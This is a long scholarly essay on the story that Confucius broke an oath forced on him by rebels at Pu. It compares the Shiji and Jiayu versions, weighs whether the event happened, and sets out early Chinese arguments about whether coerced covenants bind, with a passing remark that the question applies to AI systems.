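# Confucius's broken oath at Pu and the question of coerced promises

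## What happened at Pu

In the traditional account of Confucius's life (551–479 BCE), rebels who held the town of Pu stopped him on a journey and let him go only after he swore not to travel to the state of Wei (衛, which some scholars spell Wey to distinguish it from a later state of Wei, 魏). He went straight to Wei. When a disciple asked whether one may break a sworn agreement, Confucius replied that the spirits take no notice of forced oaths.

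Two early versions of the story survive. The better known is in chapter 47 of the Shiji, a history of China that the court historian Sima Qian wrote about 100 BCE; the chapter is a life of Confucius. The other is in the Kongzi Jiayu, or School Sayings of Confucius, a collection of stories whose date scholars dispute. Confucius taught trustworthiness (xin 信), which means keeping one's word, so his conduct at Pu needs explaining. His explanation is also an early answer to whether a promise made under threat is binding, which lawyers and philosophers still ask. The same question now applies to AI systems, since people can threaten or trick them into making commitments.

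### The road to Pu

In Confucius's lifetime, China was divided into states that owed nominal allegiance to the Zhou king and fought one another almost constantly. Confucius came from the eastern state of Lu, where he became minister of justice. He left around the end of 498 BCE, after a plan to tear down the strongholds of Lu's three great families had failed and he had fallen out with the head of the most powerful family. For the next fourteen years or so, he went from court to court with a group of disciples, looking for a ruler who would employ him.

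Confucius went first to Wei, where Duke Ling had ruled for nearly forty years. According to Sima Qian, the duke asked what Confucius had earned in Lu and paid him the same, sixty thousand measures of grain. Then somebody slandered Confucius, the duke had him watched, and Confucius left after ten months. He came back, left again, and eventually settled in Chen, a smaller state to the south. Three years later, while one army after another was invading Chen, he left there too.

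The road ran through Pu, a town belonging to Wei. *Accompanied by Disciples with Five Carriages* (2022), a modern Chinese retelling of the story, places Pu at what is now Changyuan in Henan province. The town was in revolt when Confucius arrived.

Sima Qian names the rebels only as the Gongshu clan. Yoshimoto's *孔子世家疏證*, a line-by-line commentary on the chapter, connects them with Gongshu Shu, a Wei nobleman who appears in the Zuozhuan, a narrative history of the period. Duke Ling disliked Gongshu Shu for his inherited wealth. Gongshu Shu then planned to move against the faction around the duke's wife, Nanzi. She told her husband that Gongshu Shu was about to rebel, and in the spring of 496 BCE the duke drove him and his supporters out of Wei. Yoshimoto dates the Pu episode to three years later, in 493 BCE, when Confucius was in his late fifties and Duke Ling was within months of his death.

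### The oath

The men of Pu stopped Confucius. One of his disciples, Gongliang Ru, was a tall, strong man who had joined the party with five chariots of his own. He had also been with Confucius at the nearby town of Kuang, where the people had held Confucius for five days because they mistook him for Yang Hu, a strongman from Lu who had once ravaged the town. Gongliang Ru declared that meeting trouble a second time must be fate, and that he would rather die fighting. He fought so hard that the men of Pu became frightened and offered to release Confucius if he agreed not to go to Wei.

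Sima Qian describes the swearing in three characters, 與之盟, "made a covenant with him". He does not quote the oath or describe the ceremony. The rebels kept their half of the bargain and let Confucius out by the east gate. In the next sentence Confucius is on his way to Wei, and Sima Qian reports no interval or change of circumstances that might excuse him.

The disciple who objected was Zigong, then in his late twenties and a native of Wei, the state Confucius had just sworn to stay out of. Zigong asked whether one may turn one's back on a covenant. It was a diplomat's question, and he would later speak for Lu in its dealings with two larger states, Wu and Qi. Confucius answered in six characters, 要盟也,神不聽.

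| Character | Sound | Sense here |
|---|---|---|
| 要 | yāo | to force, to extract by pressure; also to waylay |
| 盟 | méng | covenant |
| 也 | yě | particle that closes a statement of what something is |
| 神 | shén | spirit or spirits (Chinese does not mark the plural) |
| 不 | bù | not |
| 聽 | tīng | to listen to, to hear; also to heed or go along with |

In English: "It was a forced covenant. The spirits do not listen."

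A forced covenant (yao meng 要盟) is one that one side makes the other swear by threat or confinement. The label fits the oath at Pu, though not perfectly. The rebels made their offer because they were afraid of Gongliang Ru, so Confucius was hardly a helpless captive. But they still held the gate and would open it only if he swore the oath.

### Why the rebels cared, and what Confucius did next

Van Ess (2013), in *Einige Anmerkungen zur Biographie des Konfuzius im Shih-chi*, which compares the Shiji's life of Confucius with the Jiayu, infers that the men of Pu took him for a partisan of Wei. Later passages of the biography partly support their view, since a number of his disciples evidently held office there. Earlier passages also give the rebels grounds for suspicion. Confucius had drawn a salary from Duke Ling and paid a formal visit to Nanzi, whose accusation had brought Gongshu Shu down.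 He travelled with chariots and at least one man who could frighten a garrison, and he had now seen the state of Pu's defences for himself. Sima Qian does not present any of this as the rebels' reasoning, but what happened in Wei suggests they had judged Confucius correctly.

Duke Ling was delighted to hear that Confucius was coming and went out beyond the city to meet him. He first asked whether Pu could be attacked, and Confucius said it could. The duke hesitated because his ministers disagreed. Pu was Wei's shield against Jin and Chu, the two strongest powers of the age, and it seemed wrong for Wei to turn its own army on it. Wei had reason to fear Jin. In 502 BCE it had left the alliance that Jin led, it had since joined Qi in several attacks on Jin, and a Jin army had besieged Wei in 500.

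Confucius replied that the men of Pu were ready to die and the women were determined to protect the West River, the local land along the Yellow River. He said that those he would attack were no more than four or five people. Sima Qian, even terser here than usual, does not specify what the men would die for. Van Ess thinks they would die for the rebel cause, while the women cared more about keeping their land and would probably hold their husbands back, leaving only the ringleaders to deal with. If the men would instead sooner die than follow the Gongshu clan, the two halves of the sentence agree and the "four or five" follows more easily, because the town was loyal and the revolt was the work of a few people at the top. On both readings, Confucius was recommending an attack and expected it to take little fighting.

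The duke said "Good" but did nothing. Sima Qian explains that the duke was old, had grown slack in governing and did not employ Confucius. Confucius sighed that any ruler who employed him would see results within three years, and then he left. The duke died that summer.

What Confucius did in Wei makes it much harder to excuse his broken oath as a technicality. In Sima Qian's wording, the rebels' offer at the gate covered only where he went. But they presumably cared about his destination mainly because he might help the duke of Wei against them, and he did so in his first recorded conversation there.

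### How a covenant worked

A covenant (meng 盟) was a sworn agreement that the parties sealed with a sacrifice, calling on spirits to punish whoever broke it. The custom was widespread in this period. *春秋時代の結盟習俗について* (Takagi 1985), a study of covenant-making between roughly the eighth and fifth centuries BCE, collects cases from every level of society. States swore covenants before joint campaigns and when they made peace. After an irregular succession, the new ruler swore one with his ministers and the people of the capital. Two young women from a village in Lu swore at a local altar that if either of them had a child, she would not abandon the other.

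The parties to an oath began by killing an animal. A line in the Book of Odes, the oldest Chinese collection of poetry, mentions "three things" for swearing an oath, which commentators have long identified as a pig, a dog and a cock. The participants then drank the victim's blood or smeared it on their lips. The dead animal also showed what would happen to anyone who broke the oath. One of Takagi's examples has the same content as the promise at Pu, but nobody forced the man to swear it. Some fifty years earlier, a prince of Wei was disgusted that his brother the duke had killed the minister who restored the duke to power. He took his wife and children across the Yellow River and swore never again to set foot on Wei's soil or eat its grain. If he did, he was to end like the slaughtered bird in front of him.

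The terms were written down, and states kept the texts in special archives under official scribes, where people could consult them later. Takagi mentions that rules about rewards lay in the same archives, and that at least one ban on starting trouble took the form of a covenant, whose text lay in the Yellow River. People buried other copies, and archaeologists have found covenant texts at two sites, Houma in Shanxi and Wenxian in Henan. In the Wenxian texts, which come from the civil struggles that eventually split Jin into three, a named individual swears loyalty to the head of the Han family. If he takes up with the family's enemies, the dead former rulers of Jin will punish him. The spirits who guaranteed a covenant could therefore be past lords of the swearer's own state rather than remote gods.

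A fuller example comes from 579 BCE, when a minister of the small state of Song brokered a peace between Jin and Chu. Envoys of the two powers swore it outside the west gate of Song's capital. The Zuozhuan preserves the text, available online in the Chinese Text Project's *Duke Cheng Year 12*. Jin and Chu agreed not to take up arms against each other, to help each other in disasters, to attack anyone who harmed the other, and to keep the roads open for envoys. A curse follows these terms: "Whoever goes back on this covenant, may the bright spirits strike him down" (有渝此盟,明神殛之). The envoys also asked the spirits to ruin the offender's army and deny him the enjoyment of his state.

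No court had authority over Jin or Chu, and the Zhou king could not have compelled either of them. This threat was the only enforcement mechanism written into the agreement, and it did not remove doubts about whether the agreement would hold. When a Jin envoy came home from Chu later that year with a story of bad manners at the banquet, a senior colleague concluded that people with so little regard for ritual would certainly break their word. Takagi notes that states often abandoned covenants about alliances when the balance of power shifted, and that they met repeatedly to renew existing ones. They still swore them, because no arrangement seemed complete without one. People evidently took the spirits seriously enough to want them on record, but did not rely on them alone.

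### What "the spirits do not listen" meant

Against this background, Confucius's reply is rather technical. A covenant bound people through its curse, and the curse needed a spirit to carry it out. If the spirits did not listen to what the rebels had made him swear, no spirit would strike him down for going to Wei.

The verb tīng can mean "hear" or "heed", so Confucius's answer can be read in two ways. If it means "hear", the oath never reached the spirits who were supposed to witness it, and no real covenant was made at Pu. If it means "heed", the spirits knew what Confucius had sworn and declined to act on it. Van Ess leans towards the second reading in his paraphrase, in which even the gods do not comply with a forced covenant. A passage in the Zuozhuan supports the first. In it, a speaker in 564 BCE dismisses another forced covenant on the ground that the spirits do not attend it, which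 would leave them nothing to enforce. Yoshimoto suspects that Sima Qian took the wording of Confucius's answer from this passage. On either reading, Confucius was safe from the curse when he went on to Wei.

It is less clear that this answers Zigong. His word for "may" (kě 可) can refer to what is permitted or merely to what one can get away with, and a reply about the spirits could address either. It could mean that breaking the oath would bring no punishment. It could also mean that breaking the oath was permissible, if one assumes that spirits who guard covenants know which ones deserve guarding and that their silence is a judgment. People who relied on the same spirits to witness oaths, judge them and punish violations may not have felt much need to separate the two meanings. In the Jiayu, Confucius leaves the spirits out and objects that forcing a covenant on him was contrary to rightness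 (yi 義), the standard of what is morally fitting. He does not mention the men of Pu in either version, though they had opened the gate relying on his word.

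## How the two versions differ, and whether the event took place

The Jiayu has the Pu story in its twenty-second chapter, which collects Confucius's hardships on the road. The chapter's title is Kun shi 困誓, which van Ess translates as "Forced Oath". Most of the story runs so close to Sima Qian's wording that one writer must have copied the other, or both copied something older. The main differences are these:

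| | Shiji, chapter 47 | Jiayu, chapter 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dangers that Gongliang Ru recalls | Kuang | Kuang, and the felling of a tree in Song |
| Confucius's answer to Zigong | 要盟也,神不聽 "It was a forced covenant. The spirits do not listen." | 要我以盟,非義也 "To force a covenant on me was not right." |
| The people of Pu, in his advice to attack | Men ready to die, women determined to protect the West River | The men only |
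| Why he leaves Wei | The duke is old and slack and does not employ him; Confucius sighs that he could show results in three years | The duke looks up at a passing wild goose with a displeased face |

The tree Gongliang Ru mentions comes from another of Confucius's narrow escapes. According to Sima Qian, the marshal of Song, who wanted to kill Confucius, cut down the tree under which Confucius and his disciples were practising ceremonies. The Jiayu does not include that story, so its readers had to know it from elsewhere to understand the allusion.

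In the Shiji, Sima Qian also describes the duke watching geese, but later and in a different dispute. Duke Ling asks Confucius about battle formations, and Confucius replies that he knows about ritual vessels but has never studied armies. The next day the duke watches wild geese while they talk, and Confucius leaves for Chen. The Analects, the oldest collection of Confucius's sayings, includes the question, the answer and the departure, but not the geese. The duke therefore loses interest after Confucius refuses to discuss war in the Shiji, but after he recommends one in the Jiayu. Sima Qian's order of events is also awkward, because Confucius tells the duke that he would need to attack only a few people at Pu, then within a few months tells him that he knows nothing of military matters. Confucius makes no such disclaimer in the Jiayu.

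### Did the Jiayu's compiler clean up the story?

Van Ess went through all of Sima Qian's life of Confucius and listed fifty passages, thirty-six of which have a counterpart in the Jiayu. Where the two differ, Confucius usually comes off better in the Jiayu. Sima Qian has him pull down two of the three strongholds in Lu, but in the Jiayu he pulls down all three. In Sima Qian's account he escapes from Kuang by sending a follower to Wei for help, while in the Jiayu he stops his disciple Zilu from fighting, the two of them sing, and the besiegers leave after three verses. Van Ess showed in the first half of his study that the accounts of Confucius's birth differ too. Sima Qian writes that his parents came together "in the wilds", which sounds like illegitimacy. In the Jiayu, a respectable father explains the match to his three daughters and the youngest agrees to it.

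Van Ess sees the same tendency at Pu. The Jiayu omits the sentence about the women, who on his reading would hold their husbands back, so Confucius no longer seems to be working out the odds. Van Ess calls him a tactician in the Shiji and a moralist in the Jiayu. He also notices that the omission damages the sense, because the men are ready to die and yet Confucius needs to attack only four or five people. This gap could mean that an editor took something out.

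This is rather thin evidence about Pu in particular. The difference disappears if the men would sooner have died than follow the Gongshu clan, and leaving the women out then makes Confucius no more moral. He still breaks the oath in the Jiayu, goes to Wei and tells the duke to attack. Van Ess remarks that the scene with the goose shows how well Confucius understood military affairs, which is hard to reconcile with the label "moralist". A compiler who wanted to protect Confucius's reputation could have left out the whole episode, as van Ess's theory holds he did with Confucius's audience with Nanzi and the two occasions when rebels tempted Confucius to serve them. His decision to keep the Pu episode suggests that he saw nothing shameful in breaking such an oath.

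The wider pattern is stronger, though parts of it have an innocent explanation. The rebels' offers, the audience with Nanzi and the remark about three years are all in the Analects, and the Jiayu's compiler may not have wanted to repeat a book that every educated reader knew. Van Ess raises this possibility himself when he discusses some stories about hermits that the Jiayu also lacks. It cannot explain why the spirits are missing at Pu, since that line is not in the Analects. But the Jiayu also lacks the appeals to Heaven that Sima Qian has Confucius make at Kuang, after his visit to Nanzi, and in Song. The compiler may have preferred to leave out supernatural guarantors, whatever he thought about oaths.

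The best single clue to the Jiayu's date is the word jianxiong 姦雄, roughly "villainous hero", which appears in a different story, about an execution that Confucius ordered in Lu. Van Ess knows of the word elsewhere only in the Hanshu, a history of the first century CE, and in later works. Two earlier books tell the same story but use other words. This is hard to explain unless somebody wrote or rewrote the Jiayu passage long after Sima Qian's death, but it helps date only that passage.

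The Jiayu version may instead be closer to the original. Van Ess concedes that Sima Qian may have dramatised older material that survives in the Jiayu in a plainer form. This is a reasonable theory for Pu, and Yoshimoto's *孔子世家疏證* supplies most of the evidence it needs. Sima Qian certainly knew the Zuozhuan passage that Yoshimoto suspects is behind the reply about the spirits, because he used it in his chapter on the state of Zheng. The remark about three years comes from the Analects, with the sigh added. If Sima Qian put both into an existing story, that story would have looked much like the Jiayu version, and the answer about rightness could be the original one. Yoshimoto also observes that Sima Qian liked a dramatic scene. For the danger in Song, he chose the scene with the tree over the account in Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, who has Confucius slip through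 the state in disguise.

The Pu episode does not settle which theory is right. Across the whole collection, the pattern and the late vocabulary make it more likely that the Jiayu's compiler reworked Sima Qian's text than the reverse. But van Ess warns that nearly every parallel between the two books can be explained in two ways, and that there is no definitive answer about which came first.

### How old is the Jiayu?

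For centuries, scholars commonly accused Wang Su (195–256 CE), the scholar behind the third-century edition of the Jiayu, of forging it. Cui Shu, a Qing dynasty historian who wrote around 1800, held that Wang Su composed the book to support his arguments against Zheng Xuan, the leading commentator of the previous century. A collection of sayings from Confucius's own family would have been useful to quote in such a dispute.

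Robert Kramers took a milder view in 1950. He thought that Wang Su had compiled the book from a mixture of old material and material fairly recent at the time. Almost everything in the Jiayu has a counterpart in another surviving text, and a number of those counterparts are certainly older than the Shiji. Bruce Brooks went much further in 1996. He proposed that the first twenty-seven chapters are roughly the book that the historian Ban Gu knew in the first century CE, and that they go back to Kong family traditions that existed by about 150 BCE. The Pu story is in chapter 22, so if Brooks is right, it was circulating about fifty years before Sima Qian wrote his version. Van Ess finds the matter much less clear.

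Excavations in the 1970s showed that Wang Su cannot have invented most of the material in the Jiayu. At Dingzhou in Hebei, archaeologists opened the tomb of a Han prince who died in 55 BCE and found bamboo strips with short stories about Confucius and his disciples. At Fuyang in Anhui, a tomb of 165 BCE contained a wooden board listing the titles of such stories. Many of the stories and titles have counterparts in the Jiayu, and the Fuyang tomb dates from more than three centuries before Wang Su was born.

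The finds do much less to support or weaken van Ess's argument. It requires only that an editor with access to the Shiji changed the wording of old stories, not that Wang Su invented anything, and a general stock of early Confucius stories is compatible with that. The old charge of forgery has largely collapsed, but who first wrote "not right", and when, remains about as uncertain as before.

### Did it happen?

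The Jiayu adds little evidence that the event took place. If its compiler took the story from Sima Qian, it adds none. If both men used an older text, their accounts still rest on a single source, now lost and of unknown date. Yoshimoto writes that the episode appears in no document other than Sima Qian's, evidently not counting the Jiayu as a separate source. Sima Qian wrote nearly four hundred years after the supposed event.

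The story's absence from earlier books is some evidence against it, but not decisive. The Analects has two sayings from the danger at Kuang, and Mencius mentions the plot in Song, but neither mentions Pu. One chapter of the Zhuangzi, a Daoist classic that dwells on Confucius's misfortunes, lists the tree in Song, his troubles in Wei and the time he nearly starved between Chen and Cai, but not Pu. That list is incomplete, though, since it also omits the siege at Kuang, which another chapter narrates. It is more surprising that none of Confucius's early critics seems to have used the story. Rival schools collected discreditable anecdotes about him, and one in which he breaks a sworn covenant as soon as he is out of the gate would have served their purpose.

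The dates are a further difficulty. The Zuozhuan dates only two events in Confucius's years of wandering, his presence in Chen in 492 BCE and his return from Wei to Lu in 484. Yoshimoto concludes that Sima Qian inferred nearly every other date in the biography, and these inferences sometimes conflict. Sima Qian's chapter on the state of Cai has Confucius arrive there in 493, the year in which the biography has him at Pu and in Wei.

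Even the lengths of Confucius's stays look artificial, since he tends to spend either one year or three in a place. Yoshimoto suspects that Sima Qian took these figures partly from the saying in the Analects that a ruler who employed Confucius would see some results within a year and success within three. Sima Qian has Confucius sigh these words after the conversation about Pu. Van Ess wonders whether this is ironic, since Confucius had just spent three years in Chen and achieved nothing. If Yoshimoto is right, the three years in Chen came from the saying, which would explain the coincidence without irony.

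The reason given for the journey is just as doubtful. Sima Qian writes that Confucius left Chen because Jin and Chu were taking turns invading it and Wu had also attacked it. Wu did invade in 494, but Jin was in a civil war and in no position to march on Chen, and Chu was on good terms with Chen. Yoshimoto thinks that Sima Qian made up the explanation to give Confucius a reason to resume his travels.

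The duke drove out Gongshu Shu, the head of the clan, in the spring of 496. In the Zuozhuan, Gongshu Shu flees to Lu and one of his associates goes to Song, but there is no revolt at Pu. If the clan did seize the town, the obvious time was 497 or 496, when the quarrel was at its height. By 493 Gongshu Shu had been abroad for three years. Some of his kinsmen may have held out or come back, but no record of that survives.

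Yoshimoto's ingenious explanation for the misfit is that the whole episode may once have stood under 497. In Sima Qian's account of that year, just after the danger at Kuang, Confucius "left and then passed through Pu" (去即過蒲), where nothing happens. The story of the oath, four years later, opens with the same two characters, 過蒲, "passing through Pu". In this reconstruction, the story was moved to 493 because, by Sima Qian's reckoning, Confucius had already left Wei in 497. The two characters were left behind, and somebody later added "left and then" to make them read smoothly. Yoshimoto offers this only as a possibility, but it would put the story back beside the Gongshu affair, where it fits much better.

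It would also put Pu next to Kuang, which bears on a bolder proposal by the twentieth-century historian Qian Mu. In the title of an essay that Yoshimoto cites, Qian proposed that the danger at Kuang is a garbled report of the passage through Pu and has nothing to do with Yang Hu. The geography supports him, since Du Yu, a commentator of the third century CE, places both towns south-west of Changyuan. In both stories, local people stop Confucius on the road and hold him, and afterwards he goes to Wei. Gongliang Ru does speak of Kuang and Pu as separate dangers, but a writer who had inherited two versions of one event would have needed a line like that to join them.

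The people of Kuang had a real grievance, which counts against Qian Mu's theory that the Kuang story derives from an original event at Pu. In 504 an army from Lu took the town, and Yang Hu was on the campaign. This gives the tale of mistaken identity some historical basis, even if Sima Qian got its details wrong. (He has Confucius appeal for help to a minister of Wei who was already active in 632.) Qian Mu's theory also gives little support to anyone who wants to reject the story of the broken oath, since it treats Pu as the original event. However, the trouble at Pu could be real and the covenant a later embellishment.

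Others distrusted the biography as a whole. Su Zhe, an eleventh-century statesman and scholar, thought Sima Qian's portrait of Confucius so bad that he rewrote it. In the preface to his own history, translated in Liu (2019), *When the Reader Became the Book*, Su Zhe calls Sima Qian "careless and credulous". He complained that debaters of the Warring States period, roughly the two and a half centuries before 221 BCE, had stretched or trimmed old events to suit their arguments, and that Sima Qian believed them all. Such a debater might have produced the neat exchange about whether one may break a covenant. Cui Shu was harsher and, according to van Ess, estimated that seventy to eighty per cent of the biography was slander.

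Cui Shu's figure needs some care, although some of his objections are good. For instance, Confucius's host in Wei appears as an active politician more than sixty years earlier. But to call a report "slander" is to judge Confucius's character as well as the sources, and a critic who is already sure that a sage would not have done something will easily reject a report that he did. That reasoning cannot count against the story of the oath at Pu, because whether a good man could break the oath is the point in dispute.

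On this evidence, Confucius may well have run into trouble somewhere near Pu in the 490s BCE. The covenant is much more doubtful, and the wording of his answer is not reliable as a quotation. These doubts matter to anyone who judges Confucius's honesty by the story, cites his conduct as a precedent, or treats the episode as evidence of how people in his lifetime dealt with forced oaths, because all three uses require the event to have happened.

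The argument does not depend on whether the event took place. The idea that spirits stay away from forced covenants appears in the Zuozhuan, which Yoshimoto dates to around 370 BCE, well over two centuries before Sima Qian attributed it to Confucius. By about 100 BCE, Sima Qian could make that attribution without offering any excuse for it. Whoever first wrote that the covenant was "not right" also thought Confucius could properly have said so.

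## The case that a forced covenant never binds

Confucius gave Zigong a conclusion without an argument. The fullest early argument for it is in the Zuozhuan, under the year 564 BCE, thirteen years before Confucius was born. The speakers are ministers of Zheng, a state between Jin in the north and Chu in the south, both of which wanted it as an ally. Zheng had just sworn a covenant with Jin under threat and was about to change sides.

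### Zheng's covenant with Jin

A coalition under Jin had invaded Zheng that year. None of the allied rulers wanted to fight on, so Jin accepted Zheng's submission and the two sides met at Xi to swear a covenant. The Chunqiu, the court chronicle of Lu on which the Zuozhuan comments, calls it a "joint covenant". A. Taeko Brooks's *The League of the North* (2010) counts only 16 covenants with that label among the chronicle's 104. One early commentary takes the label to mean that the parties had a common desire, which hardly fits this case.

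A Jin officer had drafted the covenant, which bound Zheng to obey only Jin's commands from that day on and put it under a curse if it had any other intention. Zisi, Zheng's leading minister, hurried forward and said that Heaven had brought disaster on Zheng by setting it between two great states. He said these states showed Zheng no kindness and used disorder to force it into agreements, so that its spirits went without sacrifices, its people could not enjoy the produce of their land, and suffering families had nowhere to complain. He then swore a different pledge under the same curse, that Zheng would follow only a state that had propriety and was strong enough to protect its people.

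A Jin commander told him to change the wording. Zizhan, another minister of Zheng, refused, saying that Zheng had declared these words to the great spirits and that if it could alter them, it could also betray Jin. Zhi Ying, the senior Jin commander, then gave way. He told his colleague that Jin lacked virtue and was violating ritual by forcing others to swear, and that such a state could not preside over covenants. He proposed that they swear, go home, rest the army and win Zheng over later by better conduct. The two sides swore, apparently leaving both undertakings in place.

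Jin was dissatisfied with the result and attacked Zheng's gates again the following month before withdrawing. Then the king of Chu invaded, and Zisi prepared to make peace with him. Two colleagues, Zikong and Zijiao, objected that Zheng had sworn to a great state and that the blood of the sacrifice was not yet dry on their mouths. They asked whether they might turn their backs on the covenant. Zigong asked almost the same question on the road from Pu, using the same word for "may".

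### The ministers' argument

Zisi and Zizhan first replied that Zheng would be keeping its word and would not dare betray its oath. The covenant, they said, required Zheng to follow only the strong, and Chu was the strong one because its army had arrived and Jin had not come to help. This was a misquotation. At Xi, Zisi had promised to follow a state that had propriety as well as strength, and whose strength could protect the people, but his summary mentioned only strength.

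They went on to deny that the covenant held at all:

1. A forced covenant has no substance (要盟無質).
2. The spirits do not attend it (神弗臨也).
3. They attend only trustworthiness (所臨唯信), which vouches for people's words and is the chief part of goodness.
4. Bright spirits do not regard a forced covenant as clean (明神不蠲要盟).
5. So one may turn one's back on it (背之可也).

Confucius left it unclear whether breaking the oath was permissible or merely safe. The ministers draw the conclusion themselves, using the terms of the question.

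The ministers' argument rests mostly on their claim about substance, which they do not defend. Their word for it, zhì 質, also means a hostage, a person whom one state hands to another as security. Another passage in the Zuozhuan helps to explain the connection. In the eighth century BCE the Zhou king and the ruler of Zheng exchanged sons to guarantee good relations, which broke down anyway once the king died. The passage includes the comment that hostages are no use when trust does not come from within. The ministers seem to have thought the same of oaths. In their view, blood and curses cannot make a covenant solid without trust, and a threat can make someone say the words but cannot create that trust.

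The same comment recommends that the two sides bind themselves by ritual (要之以禮). The verb, yāo, is the one translated as "forced" in "forced covenant". Zisi had used it at Xi when he complained that the great states bound Zheng by disorder (亂以要之). Every covenant constrains the people who swear it, so Zisi was objecting to the means of constraint rather than to constraint itself.

The ministers' argument also depends on the idea that the spirits care more about conduct than correct ritual. In an earlier study, *Heaven, Li, and the Formation of the Zuozhuan* (2003), Brooks examined the Zuozhuan's 131 passages on Heaven. Correct sacrifice clearly matters for its own sake in only one of them, while in fourteen others Heaven rewards or punishes people for how they behave. In one of these fourteen, a man dreams that Heaven will reward him if he sacrifices. An adviser remarks that the spirits reward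 goodness and punish depravity, but the man sacrifices anyway and goes into exile the next day. People who thought like this would not have expected a properly slaughtered animal to make a covenant hold. Brooks concludes that the Zuozhuan grew by stages over much of the fourth century BCE, so the debate is better evidence of how people argued then than of what anyone said in 564.

Zizhan's position is hard to defend. At Xi he had refused to change the covenant's wording because Zheng had already declared it to the great spirits, but a few weeks later he maintained that spirits do not attend forced covenants. Zheng was also about to make a covenant with Chu, which had invaded too, so by the ministers' reasoning that oath would have no more substance than the one to Jin.

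Still, Zheng had better excuses than Confucius. Jin had attacked it again after the covenant and then left it to face Chu alone. Zhi Ying accepted this excuse the following year. When a colleague wanted to punish Zheng for swearing to Chu again, he answered that Jin could neither hold off Chu nor protect Zheng, so Zheng had committed no crime. But the rebels of Pu had kept their side of the bargain, and nobody was threatening Confucius once he was through the gate, so his only defense was that the covenant was void from the start.

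Zheng's later behaviour makes that argument look rather convenient, because it provoked an invasion and so could not easily plead that the invaders had left it no choice. In 562 its ministers decided that Zheng would be safest as a firm ally of Jin, but that Jin was not trying hard enough to keep it. On Zizhan's advice they attacked Song so that Jin and its allies would invade. They planned to submit to the invaders, swear to Chu when its army came, and then pay Jin off. Zheng swore a covenant with the invaders, and its curse called on the gods who oversee covenants, the famous mountains and rivers, and the ancestors of twelve states. Within two months Zheng was attacking Song alongside Chu.

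In 551 the Zheng statesman Zichan had to explain these years to Jin. He said that Chu was still strong and had treated Zheng with propriety, and that Zheng had been afraid Jin would blame it for failing to respect that. Strength and propriety were the terms Zisi had inserted in the covenant at Xi. Zichan did not say that the covenant had been forced on Zheng. Telling a great power that oaths sworn to it did not count would have been tactless, but he evidently also thought that Jin would respect only the plea that Zheng had kept the terms.

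### Three grounds for calling an oath void

The debate contains three grounds for calling a forced oath void: the witnesses do not accept it, forcing it was wrong, or the person who swore it never gave any real trust. Confucius relies on the first ground in the Shiji and the second in the Jiayu. Zhi Ying, who was on the side that forced an oath, also admitted that doing so was wrong. Zisi and Zizhan combine the first and third grounds. Confucius does not claim in either version that he swore insincerely.

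The differences show when a demand is just but still backed by force. Dong Fenfen's study of early oath texts, *从侯马、温县载书看春秋誓辞及誓约文化*, describes lawsuits from the Western Zhou period (before 771 BCE) in which the loser had to swear to obey the verdict. In one bronze inscription, a man called Muniu swears to make no more trouble over matters great or small, and pays a fine in metal. Such oaths were binding, and officials recorded them as legal evidence.

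| Ground | A court makes the loser swear to obey a just verdict | A swindler swears freely and does not mean it | A captive promises under threat, calling on no spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The witnesses do not accept the oath | Void, if force alone keeps them away | Binding, unless they also require sincerity | Does not apply |
| Forcing the oath was wrong | Binding | Binding | Void |
| The swearer gave no real trust | Void, if the loser resents it | Void | Void, unless the captive means it |

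If force alone keeps the spirits away, Muniu's oath is void, and so is a robber's oath to return what he stole. So is a peace that a beaten army swears beneath its own city walls, as the small state of Jiao did to Chu in 700 BCE. A believer can reply that the spirits distinguish a court from a robber and choose which oaths to attend on that basis. But then their reason for choosing would apply whether or not any spirits were there. The appeal to witnesses therefore depends on one of the other grounds.

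Lack of trust cannot by itself free someone from a covenant, because a swindler gives no real trust either and nobody thinks that this frees him. In 700 BCE the duke of Lu tried to reconcile Song with Zheng. Song swore a covenant with him, kept him talking through two more meetings and then refused to make peace. The Zuozhuan comments that a covenant is no use if trust does not follow, and blames Song for having none. Zisi and Zizhan used almost the same premise to acquit Zheng. They needed to show that a threat makes real trust impossible to give, so that the swearer is not at fault. That may often be true, but not of a captive who is grateful to go free and means what he swears.

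The answer in the Jiayu works better. Muniu's oath stands because a judge does him no wrong by making him swear, while rebels who stop a traveller and make him swear do wrong him, so his oath doesn't bind. However, being wronged by the rebels does not by itself show that Confucius owes them nothing. He needs a further principle, perhaps that nobody should gain a right by doing wrong. He also has to explain what was wrong at Pu. Staying out of Wei was easy and harmed nobody directly, so he must be objecting to how the rebels got the promise. They could answer that they were defending their town against a man who did go on to recommend an attack on it.

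Even so, rightness is the best of the three grounds, because it can distinguish a promise forced by a judge from one forced by a robber. But it releases only people who have been wronged, so it does not support the claim that a forced covenant never binds.

### Other people who swore under threat

Yan Ying, a minister of Qi, changed the words of an oath he was forced to swear, which suggests that forced covenants were not plainly void. If they had been, it would have been sensible to swear whatever was demanded. In 548 BCE a nobleman named Cui Zhu had his duke killed for sleeping with Cui's wife. He put a new duke on the throne and, with his ally Qing Feng, made the people of the capital swear an oath in the great temple that began "Whoever does not side with Cui and Qing". Yan Ying looked up to heaven and sighed. Calling on God on High as his witness, he swore instead to side only with those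 who were loyal to the ruler and served the good of the state, and then took the blood.

This was dangerous. Cui Zhu killed the court scribe who recorded that he had murdered his ruler, then two of the scribe's brothers who wrote the same thing. When another brother wrote it again, Cui Zhu let him live. Someone had already urged him to kill Yan Ying, but he thought sparing such a popular man would win him support.

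If the ministers of Zheng were right that spirits do not attend a forced oath, Yan Ying gained nothing by changing the words of the one Cui Zhu imposed. He may have been making a public protest rather than avoiding a curse. Even so, he did not want to say the words and disregard them later. Zisi had taken the same care over the wording at Xi. People also cared about the wording of oaths they swore freely. In 722 BCE a duke of Zheng swore in anger not to see his mother again until they reached the Yellow Springs, the underworld, but he soon regretted it. An official suggested that he dig down to water and meet her in the tunnel, and he did.

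Yan Ying's care may have helped his reputation. Three years after the oath in the temple, Qing Feng tried to draw him into a quarrel with two other nobles. Yan Ying declined, promised to keep quiet about it and offered to swear a covenant. Qing Feng's messenger told him that his word was enough.

Forced oaths were also common in struggles for power. Yang Hu, the strongman the people of Kuang mistook Confucius for, forced a covenant on Ji Huanzi, the head of the leading family in Lu. In 480 BCE conspirators in Wei forced the minister Kong Kui to swear. Even Zikong, who had objected to breaking the covenant with Jin, tried to impose one. When rebels killed Zisi in 563, Zikong took over the government of Zheng and drew up a covenant that required the officials to obey him. When they resisted, he prepared to execute them, but Zichan warned him that he could not govern against the anger of so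 many and persuaded him to burn the text. Men like these presumably expected a forced oath to hold at least some of those who swore it, and they had some grounds for this, since a famous duke of Qi is supposed to have kept one.

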